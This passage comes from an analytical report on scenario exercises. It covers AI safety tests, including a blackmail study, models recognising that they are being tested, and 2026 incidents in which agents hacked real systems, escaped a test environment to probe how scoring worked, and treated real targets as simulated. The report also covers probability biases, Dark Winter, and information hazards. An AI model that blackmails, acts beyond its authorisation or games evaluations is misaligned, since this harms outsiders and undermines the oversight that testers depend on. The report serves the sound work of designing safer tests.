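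Critics called the story contrived. Lynch and colleagues accept much of this criticism, acknowledging that they had placed the important facts close together and left the model few options besides failure and harm. A real assistant would have thousands of dull messages to read and other ways to object. The 96% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would blackmail a real employer. The study still showed that models could choose blackmail without being told to, which a developer would want to know before giving a model access to staff email.

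Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. That is encouraging, but the scenario had been public for months, and the models may not behave as well in an unfamiliar one.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of scenario can affect results. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its own coding tasks in a simulation and looked for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a different simulation, AISI found that Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse when attacking an outsider would help it finish a hard task.

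### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave well because it has recognised the story as a test. In another version of the blackmail experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. If the same happens in other tests, a low rate of misbehaviour may reflect an unconvincing story.

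The gap does not prove that suspicion caused the restraint, because the runs were grouped by whether the model called the story a test. The model may have been more likely to say this in runs where it was already inclined to behave well. To test for causation, researchers have to change the evidence that the story is a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

Newer models still notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests.

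Better disguises are only a partial solution. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the human operators, despite countermeasures. Organisers can instead run the same story with stronger and weaker signs that it is real, then report the rate for each version. If the rates differ widely, the lower one is no reason for reassurance.

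### When the model treats real systems as part of the story

The opposite error harmed outsiders in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Each model was given a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on.

Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 describes four different failures:

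- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site and got into a security company's live database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 realised that a company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, because it had a similar name to the fictional one.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's replays from earlier points it kept attacking.
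- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models seemed to believe the targets were simulated. It later decided this was too generous. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, and had acted recklessly.

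In a further experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack and added signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only a blunt statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original attack every time. A model's written remarks about its situation can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

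In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The improvement is real, but nobody knows what the rate would be on live systems. The incidents also led Anthropic to raise, from very low to low, its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment.

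OpenAI (2026) describes a similar problem in an exercise at Irregular, where a model attacked a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Irregular told OpenAI that models from other developers had been involved in related incidents in the same environment. OpenAI attributes the open internet connection to a misconfiguration. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said instead that the connection was there for realism, but that the companies had not fully agreed on how the tests would run. Either way, a written agreement and a network check before the test might have prevented the break-in.

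AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Some agents reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left online, so the ten runs were not independent.

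AISI had told the agents which networks were in scope but had not explained how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. These problems cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was different because the agents broke out of their test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI had set its models a hacking challenge before release. The agents reached the internet, used stolen credentials and entered part of Hugging Face's live systems. Early accounts said they were looking for the answers. METR investigated and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated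 from one another had been exchanging messages.

| Exercise | What kept agents away from outsiders | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | A statement that there was no internet access | The statement was false |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | The same statement | The statement was false, and the target shared its name with a real site |
| AISI's ranges | A list of networks in scope | The internet was open, and the rules did not cover its use |
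| OpenAI's challenge before the Hugging Face break-in | A closed test environment | The agents found a way out |

### Isolation that does not depend on the prompt

To measure how quickly an instruction loses its effect, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's harmful actions with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. The incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a rule at the top of the prompt would have been thousands of words earlier in the context by the time it mattered.

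The network itself should therefore make it impossible for the agent to reach outsiders. The prompt should still state the scope, because Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. But nobody's safety should depend on that sentence. For Larkfield's range, this would mean:

- blocking every outside connection by default, and copying the tools that the agent needs into the range beforehand
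- trying to reach the internet from inside the range before each run, and cancelling the run if anything answers
- checking that no real organisation uses the names in the story
- having a person solve the exercise by a permitted route first, and giving the agent a way to give up
- wiping the range after each attempt and keeping simultaneous agents apart
- watching the agent's actions live, with an automatic stop

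Live monitoring matters because logs can sit unread. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after its first search of roughly 141,000 logs had missed it. AISI noticed its own problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because general security software flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The monitor also needs to judge the agent's actions, whatever reasons it gives for them. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described everything as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour.

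Real attackers use the internet, so an agent tested in strict isolation may look weaker than it is. AISI plans to keep some realism by allowing only specific connections and requiring a reason for each. That seems a sensible compromise for a government laboratory with its own security team. But Larkfield has no such team to watch the range overnight, and it can learn whether an agent would reach the customer files without connecting the range to anything.

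## How a convincing story can mislead

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it more specific and so less probable, but a well-chosen detail often makes it feel more likely. Experiments found this effect in students and in professional forecasters. People who work through a believable attack can therefore overestimate how likely it is, or prepare only for the version they saw.

### Why detail persuades

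Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If six criminals defraud Larkfield through its claims assistant next year, then criminals defraud Larkfield next year, so the detailed scenario cannot be more probable than the general one.

People often judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the description said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right, so the error came from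 how well the extra detail fitted the character.

Another experiment is closer to a threat-actor scenario. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then ranked what the police might conclude by how likely it was. In one group, 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above his being a drug addict. A second group saw the same statement with a motive added, to stop the employee from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. Adding the motive should have lowered the ranking, because it rules out killings for any other reason. Motivation is also the first heading in the template for Larkfield's fraud group.

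Tversky and Kahneman then tested forecasts of events in 1983. They asked students the question about the flood and asked attendees of a forecasting congress in Istanbul the other two. Most of the 115 congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged an outcome alone, and another judged the same outcome together with a cause.

| Outcome | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, with the cause |
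|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Different forecasters judged each version, and the mention of Poland may have improved the second group's estimate by alerting them to a danger the first group had overlooked. That explanation does not apply to another question, in which each student compared two statements directly. Of these students, 58% thought a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

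Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second. Players in a tabletop exercise spend hours on the easier question. They accept that the attack has begun and discuss what follows, so they learn nothing about how often such attacks begin.

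Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist John Carroll, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought he was more likely to win than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. Students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while imagining vague and unfamiliar symptoms had the opposite effect. Slow tampering with training data is hard to picture, unlike payroll theft, so an organisation that rehearses both may still worry too little about the tampering.

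### Five likely steps

Suppose the fraud on Larkfield has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success regardless of how the others went.

| Step | Chance that the plan has worked so far |
|---|---|
| The group obtains policyholders' details | 80% |
| The assistant approves the false claims | 64% |
| The money reaches accounts that the group controls | 51% |
| Nobody at Larkfield notices for eight weeks | 41% |
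| The group gets away | 33% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33. Although each step is likely to succeed, the whole plan fails about two times in three, and that is only if a group tries it. If the chance that a group tries this year is one in ten, the chance that this particular fraud succeeds this year is about 3%.

Conversely, people tend to underestimate the chance of an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. If Larkfield faces ten unrelated kinds of fraud, each with a 5% chance of succeeding this year, the chance of at least one succeeding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A board that has seen only the fraud-group exercise may therefore worry too much about that group while underestimating the overall risk of fraud.

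### Dark Winter

In June 2001, former senior officials played the US National Security Council during a smallpox attack in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise at Andrews Air Force Base. The scenario spanned 14 days. By day 13, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), about 16,000 people had smallpox, 1,000 had died and vaccine was running out, while federal and state officials disagreed about how to contain the disease. The scenario projected up to three million infections and one million deaths.

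Much of this depended on how many people each patient would infect. According to Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, the designers assumed that each would infect ten others, and that this would continue for several generations of transmission. J. Michael Lane, a former director of smallpox eradication at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said that patients had rarely infected more than two or three people. They could not pass on the virus until they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. Lane also thought it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

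The difference between a transmission rate of three and a rate of ten grows with each generation. Ten initial cases lead to 270 new cases in the third generation at a rate of three, and 10,000 at a rate of ten. The CDC table *Estimates of cumulative total smallpox cases after 365 days without any interventions* shows the same effect at lower rates. Ten initial cases become 2,190 after 180 days if each person infects 1.5 others, and 2.2 million if each infects three, so doubling the rate multiplies the total by about a thousand. After a year the higher rate gives 774 billion cases, roughly a hundred times the number of people alive, so the later figures are useful only as a warning about the method.

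Defenders of a high rate could point to real outbreaks. In 1970, 19 people fell ill after a patient with an unusual cough spread the infection through a German hospital, including a visitor who had only walked into the lobby. In Poland in 1963, 99 people fell ill before health authorities recognised the disease. The virus might also spread differently in a modern city where few people are vaccinated. These are good reasons to rehearse a severe outbreak, as long as everyone knows it is an extreme case.

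Some of the exercise's findings depend more than others on the rate of spread. If the disease had spread more slowly, the vaccine might not have run out. The quarrel between federal and state officials depends less on the rate, because they would face the question of who may close a city even in a small outbreak.

The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page now describes the scenario and modelling inputs as fictional and the exercise as a training resource. But Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to the exercise several times, and the government planned to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people. Scientific American reports that the plan relied partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. Lane would have vaccinated about 40,000 first responders first, then people who had been in contact with a patient. Ken Alibek, a former head of the Soviet biological weapons programme,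 supported wider vaccination because even a small outbreak would be "economically and psychologically devastating". He had an interest in the answer because his company worked on treatments for such weapons, but his argument does not depend on a transmission rate of ten.

Even with a realistic rate, the government could not have known how much vaccine to buy. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* looked at 14 past outbreaks and found that authorities had vaccinated from 9 to 102,857 people per case. For an outbreak of 4,200 cases, its middle estimate was about nine million doses, with a range of 14,700 to 29 million. An exercise that gives players one figure for the vaccine they need hides this uncertainty.

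### Preparing for the wrong plot

A biological attack did come in October 2001, but the attacker used anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. Dark Winter had identified the right kind of danger, yet its hardest questions, about quarantine and mass vaccination, barely applied.

Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, sees a larger failure of this kind before the attacks of September 2001. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, Lawson (2026) disputes the 9/11 Commission's verdict that the government had lacked imagination. He says officials in the 1990s imagined so many new technological threats, including cyberattacks and bioterrorism, that they did not know which to focus on. The essay shows that these threats occupied officials' attention, but it is harder to show that officials would have caught the hijackers if they had worried less about them.

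In November 2026, outages hit banks, air travel and the National Security Agency within days of one another, and many people suspected a cyberattack. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who blamed "maintenance and technical changes" and said that the outages were separate. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for security flaws found by AI had caused systems to fail. But officials traced the halt to US flights to a different cause, the replacement of copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had "fully explained anything".

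An organisation that had rehearsed only cyberattacks would have been partly prepared. It would have known whom to call when payments stopped, but it might have rushed out more security updates, which could have made things worse if an update had caused the failure.

### Lawson's criticism of "day after" rehearsals

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The planning focused mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". The companies did not expect regulation to pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

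Five days later, Lawson (2026) replied in *The Day After 2* that cyber policy had followed this script for thirty years. In it, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless the story frightens it into acting sooner. When serious people rehearse a disaster, journalists then treat the rehearsal as evidence that one is coming. Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and to the RAND exercises that borrowed its name. He calls the AI companies' versions "useful fiction", meaning stories that a company wants a particular audience to hear, in this case Congress.

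Lawson's best evidence is that some of the old scenarios were poor forecasts. He points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, the attacker in RAND's cyber exercises of the 1990s, and that cyberattacks have been the least effective part of Iran's response. The growing alarm among RAND's players also supports his point about persuasion. But a scenario that forecasts poorly can still teach something true. RAND's warning that an attack is hard to tell from an accident described November 2026 very well.

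OpenAI told Curi that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and are meant to help it prepare for a variety of circumstances. RAND defends its AI exercises in similar terms, and Lawson accepts that contingency planning matters. This defence works for an exercise that leads a company to practise shutting down its own agents, because the practice is useful even if the disaster never happens. It is much weaker when the company uses the story to persuade legislators, who have to decide how likely the disaster is before they can judge whether a law is worth the burden it imposes. Curi also found that many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, a prediction that anyone can check in October 2027.

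The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests, so runaway agents are not just fiction. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* mentions an attack on US water systems with a script apparently written by AI. None of these incidents cut off essential services on the scale the companies were rehearsing. The November outages came closest, but officials found no attacker behind them.

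The security specialists interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also disagree with the sense of inevitability. They think familiar security controls and policy choices can largely contain the risks. The open letter reported by Axios asked for several such measures, including fixing the most dangerous weaknesses and sharing threat intelligence. The more than 100 companies that signed it warned that organisations had only months to prepare, but they promised no money and set no deadlines. Lawson's suspicion of their motives is therefore reasonable, but neither that suspicion nor a thirty-year record of false alarms shows that the companies are wrong about the danger. The record comes from a time when no AI agent could carry out a long attack by itself.

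### Changing the story

The simplest remedy is to run several scenarios with different causes. Three attackers with different motives may all lead to the same discussion of the same stolen password. Larkfield would learn more from the fraud group, the assistant that approves too many claims by itself, and a faulty update that pays every customer twice. The faulty update would have been good practice for November 2026. Each extra exercise takes time, so a small company might play one in full and spend twenty minutes on each of the others, asking only which decisions would change.

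Organisers can also keep the story and vary the number its outcome depends on. Atlantic Storm, a later smallpox exercise, used a transmission rate of one to three, according to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*, but it kept another extreme assumption, attacks on several countries in a single day. *Pacific Eclipse* (2021) describes a 2019 exercise that modelled the epidemic under different conditions and tested the effect of interventions. If players would make the same choice at rates of two, three and ten, the dispute over the rate doesn't affect their decision, but if their choice changes, they know to research the rate further.

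Players should also be free to reject the premise. Before the first inject, each can write down the assumption they find hardest to believe and what they would do differently if it were false. An epidemiologist could have objected to Dark Winter's transmission rate of ten in one line. Players might use objections to avoid an unpleasant decision, so the facilitator should record each objection, carry on with the story, and return to the most serious one at the end. Evaluators must not mark anyone down for objecting.

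### Checking how likely the story is

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. The organisers should look for one before they write the story, because afterwards everybody will be thinking about the story. For example, *Transmission patterns of smallpox* reviewed natural outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War. It counted only the infections passed on by the first patients, which makes the base rate more relevant because much of the spread in an attack would also happen before anyone recognised the outbreak.

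Base rates are least reliable where technology is changing fastest. The number of insurers that lost money to AI-assisted fraud in 2023 is a poor guide to the number in 2027. An old figure is still a useful starting point if the organisers have to state what has changed and how much they are raising the estimate.

The wording of the question also matters. In another version of the heart-attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages, and 65% of them gave the narrower group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, and to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases can be "made to disappear" by using frequencies. In this test, frequencies greatly reduced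 the error but did not eliminate it.

Larkfield can copy both changes with almost no extra work. Before the exercise, it asks each player how many of 100 similar insurers will lose more than $200,000 to false claims next year, and it asks again afterwards. If the median answer rises from 4 to 15 and the players have learned nothing new about how common such fraud is, the story probably caused the rise, and the board should see both figures.

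### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to sort the evidence for a scenario in which someone misuses an AI system. It divides the investigation into three stages, and earlier examples fit these stages well.

| Stage | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Microsoft's automated phone scam worked as a proof of concept |
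| Performance | How well does it work, compared with other methods? | RAND compared attack plans from teams with and without a model |
| Observed use | Do people use it this way in the real world? | Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned |

The framework makes it harder to present a demonstration as a trend. Applied to the AI companies' rehearsals, it separates the observed use of AI in theft from banks and attacks on water systems from the claim that an AI-led attack could shut down essential services across a country. The evidence for that claim is mostly about plausibility and performance, and much of it comes from test networks with no active defenders.

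Each stage has limits. A model that fails a plausibility test may succeed with a better prompt or better tools, so Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin in which testers treat the misuse as plausible if further training could plausibly close the gap. Attackers hide what they do, so evidence of observed use is always incomplete, and waiting for it makes little sense when the first case could kill thousands of people. The framework can test only misuses that somebody has already thought of.

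### Putting a probability on each step

Unlike the three stages, some recent risk models produce a number, by estimating each step of a scenario separately. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. The models divide attacks into steps taken from ATT&CK and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models acting as experts supply the estimates, each with a range, and a simulation combines them.

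This approach directly counters the conjunction error by making the multiplication visible. It also shows people where they disagree. Two managers who argue about whether the Larkfield fraud is "realistic" may find that they agree on four steps and disagree only about whether anyone would notice.

The final figure of 33% can still look far more exact than it is. If the chance of success at each of the five steps is between 70% and 90%, the chance for the whole plan is between 17% and 59%.

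Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can also give the wrong answer when the steps are linked. Suppose a fraud plan has five steps. Half of all fraud groups are skilled and succeed at each step 98% of the time, while the other half succeed 62% of the time, so the average is 80% per step. The skilled groups complete the plan about 90% of the time and the others about 9%, which makes the overall rate 50%. A modeller who multiplied the averages would report 33% and understate the danger. Modellers can avoid this error by estimating each step's success rate for attackers who have already completed the earlier steps, since they are more likely to be skilled.

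Such models are more reliable for comparing protections than for forecasting attacks. If a daily check on the total of small payments cut the fraud group's chance of going unnoticed from 80% to 40%, it would halve the group's overall chance of success, whether that had been 17% or 59%, as long as the check did not affect the other steps.

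## Keeping scenario detail from becoming an attack guide

A scenario can help a real attacker even when every fact in it is already public, because the writer has chosen a promising target and put the facts in order. Most exercises need only the attacker's goal and general method, so organisers can leave the exact procedure out of nearly everything they circulate. Leaving it out protects less than it used to, since a capable AI model may work out some of the missing steps.

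### How a scenario can help an attacker

Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that there are so many ways to do harm that an attacker faces a huge search for one that will work. A scenario writer does the same search for defenders and writes down the result. The better the writer searches, the more the result may help an attacker who reads it.

Bostrom's categories roughly fit four ways a scenario could help the group that wants to defraud Larkfield, although he was not writing about security exercises.

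| What the scenario does | At Larkfield | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Selects a target | It mentions an insurer whose AI assistant pays small claims by itself | Attention hazard: pointing out a promising idea, even a known one |
| Puts scattered facts in order | It joins the payment limit, the unwatched total and the deleted records into one plan | Template hazard: giving people a model to copy |
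| Rules out dead ends | It reports that false claims got through but a stolen password did not | Idea hazard: showing that something is possible |
| Supplies a missing step | It explains how to make a receipt that the assistant accepts | Data hazard: giving specific details |

Reports on live tests are the most likely to show an attacker which routes fail. The EU's rules for banks require a list of failed routes, which could save an intruder weeks.

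Biosecurity researchers have thought harder than most about how to judge these risks. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) starts with how much harm the information makes possible beyond what is already widely available. It compares an attack to a puzzle. Learning one missing piece completes the plan for a group that lacks only that piece, but leaves four to find for a group that lacks five. The most dangerous piece to publish is the one that is hardest to discover. Information is also more dangerous when it replaces something attackers are short of, such as money or skilled people.

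How much detail is safe to publish also depends on the likely attackers. If they are few and sophisticated, Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing what is easy to discover, because such attackers probably know it already. If they are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never discover it themselves. A bank that worries about a foreign intelligence service can therefore publish more about common weaknesses than one that worries about thousands of petty fraudsters.

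Even a warning without technical detail can give people ideas. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and then developed its own. They also report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader then studied Western biomedical publications, and that the group built a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large attack it had planned. Neither account mentions an exercise, but in al-Qaeda's case the warning seems to have given the group the idea, and the open literature supplied the methods.

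### Three levels of detail

A writer can describe an attack by its goal, its general method or its exact procedure. Larkfield's Day 19 inject tests whether anyone knows who may switch off automatic approval. It could read as follows at the first two levels of detail.

| Level | The inject |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | The claims department suspects that somebody is taking money from Larkfield with false claims. It asks whether to stop automatic approval. |
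| General method | A claims handler has found a batch of small claims that the assistant approved by itself. The customers' names differ, but the receipts look alike. She asks whether to stop automatic approval. |

At the third level, the writer would also explain how the group made receipts that the assistant accepted, how it obtained the customers' details and how it moved the money without attracting attention. None of this would help the players decide who may stop the payments.

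Giving players only the attacker's goal is enough to start an argument about authority, but it makes the exercise easier because the department has already recognised the fraud. The general method is usually the best level of detail for a tabletop, because players then have to judge whether similar receipts mean anything.

| Purpose | Detail the participants need | Detail an outside reader needs |
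|---|---|---|
| Settling who decides and who tells whom | Goal | Goal |
| Testing whether staff recognise an attack | General method | General method |
| Checking one technical defence | Exact procedure, for the testers | The result, and whether the weakness still exists |
| Grading written attack plans | Exact procedure, for the judges | Scores and the marking scheme |
| Testing an AI agent on a cyber range | Goal and limits; the agent works out the procedure | Success rates, and where attempts failed |

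In the last two cases, the danger comes from what the exercise produces. RAND's four attacker descriptions contained no method for a biological attack, but 15 teams then spent weeks writing plans for one. An AI agent may start with one sentence and leave a log of a complete break-in. An organiser who reviews only the scenario before release will miss these plans and logs, which are more dangerous than the scenario itself.

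The three levels also don't cover facts about a particular organisation. A fraud group would probably find Larkfield's $500 limit and two-week record-keeping period more useful than general advice on forgery, though neither is an attack procedure. The injects that players see reveal little of this. The facilitator's copy is more sensitive because its expected findings, such as "nobody is responsible for the total", amount to a list of Larkfield's open weaknesses.

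Larkfield can reduce that danger by fixing the weaknesses. Once somebody watches the total, the old document no longer describes the company accurately. A biological method may have no equivalent fix. Publishing everything after the repair therefore suits most fraud and software exercises, but not exercises about biological weapons.

### Traffic Light Protocol labels in practice

Many security organisations mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol, which has four main labels.

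| Label | Who may receive the information | What Larkfield might put under it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it | The facilitator's copy |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | The after-action report, until the repairs are complete |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | Lessons for other insurers |
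| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A scenario about an invented insurer, at the level of general method |

A stricter form, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, limits sharing to the recipient's own organisation. Larkfield should use it for the after-action report, because ordinary TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with clients, and Larkfield's clients include anyone who buys a policy.

The labels restrict only people who choose to follow them. A thief who steals a folder of documents can still open all of them, and will probably open the one marked RED first. Bostrom warns that an adversary may put more effort into an idea after learning that somebody wants to hide it.

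An exercise can need different sharing labels for its discussion and its scenario. The 2024 US exercise on AI security incidents took place under TLP:AMBER, but CISA released its scenario as TLP:CLEAR. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, noted in *AI Preparedness/Resilience* that CISA had published the scenario document used during play. The scenario described invented events, but the companies' players might reveal how they would really respond and what they could not do. They could speak more freely if sharing of their remarks was restricted, and outsiders could still examine and reuse the scenario.

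CISA publishes much other exercise material, including a tabletop package for defence contractors marked TLP:CLEAR (CISA, 2024). The package is a manual with blanks for the organisation's name and the date. The blank version gives an attacker very little, but a company that adds its own systems and contacts makes the document more sensitive and should change the TLP label. After-action reports can also be public, as with CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), which covers a national cyber exercise.

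### What RAND published and withheld

Mouton and colleagues wanted their study of biological attack planning to give readers enough information for a policy debate while ensuring that "no details are disclosed that could empower malicious actors". They kept the research on a protected network. Their report includes the scores, the scale and a general description of each attacker, but not the plans.

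Anyone can recalculate a team's overall score from its published scores for biology and operations, and doing so reveals the error in one team's published score. Nobody outside the project can check whether a judge was right to call a plan unworkable, because they would need to see the plan. RAND could have let a few independent experts read the plans under supervision and publish whether they agreed with the scores.

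RAND also left out the names of the two language models because it did not want single examples to give readers a false idea of any model's risk. Without the names, others cannot repeat the test on the same models or know how old the result is for a particular product.

The weakest part of RAND's approach is its use of chat excerpts. The report reproduces edited parts of four conversations in which a model gave answers that RAND calls "unfortunate". RAND rewrote the prompts to hide how the teams had got past the safeguards, and argued that the answers generally matched information already online. Even so, republishing such information can draw attention to it. A sentence on each type of question the model had answered would have told most readers what they needed to know.

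### Rules for AI developers and biosecurity researchers

Recent rules for AI developers deal with redaction in general terms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them remove material to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise lets developers publish summaries that leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

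Neither specifies how precisely a developer may describe an attack. Both also allow cuts for commercial secrecy, so readers need an explanation to tell whether a cut hides something dangerous or a trade secret. California's requirement to explain redactions is worth copying for exercise reports. The safest place for the explanation is a general note at the front, because an attacker can see from a single blacked-out paragraph where to concentrate.

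Atanda and colleagues developed a more detailed procedure for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. Researchers complete a short form when they propose a project, which usually takes less than 30 minutes. If the centre approves the project, they complete a longer form, which takes about an hour, within eight weeks of starting and no later than halfway through the project. They complete both forms again before publication. Managers review the answers and can call in a board of internal and outside experts.

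The longer form includes scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. The adjusted averages place the project in one of four groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed, with no special measures |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous parts, such as the method or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
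| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group. The grid gives busy people a common starting point, but it can hide large differences in risk. Atanda and colleagues point out that probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can fall in the same box. If the event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher. They advise managers to use extra judgment for unlikely but severe events.

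The reviewers have limited independence because managers decide when to consult the board and make the final decision. A research centre gains attention and funding from what it publishes, so its managers have a reason to approve publication too readily. They also have a reason to be too cautious, since a leak would embarrass them and withholding a report rarely would. It would be better if an outside expert had to agree before the most serious scenarios were released.

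### The case for publishing more

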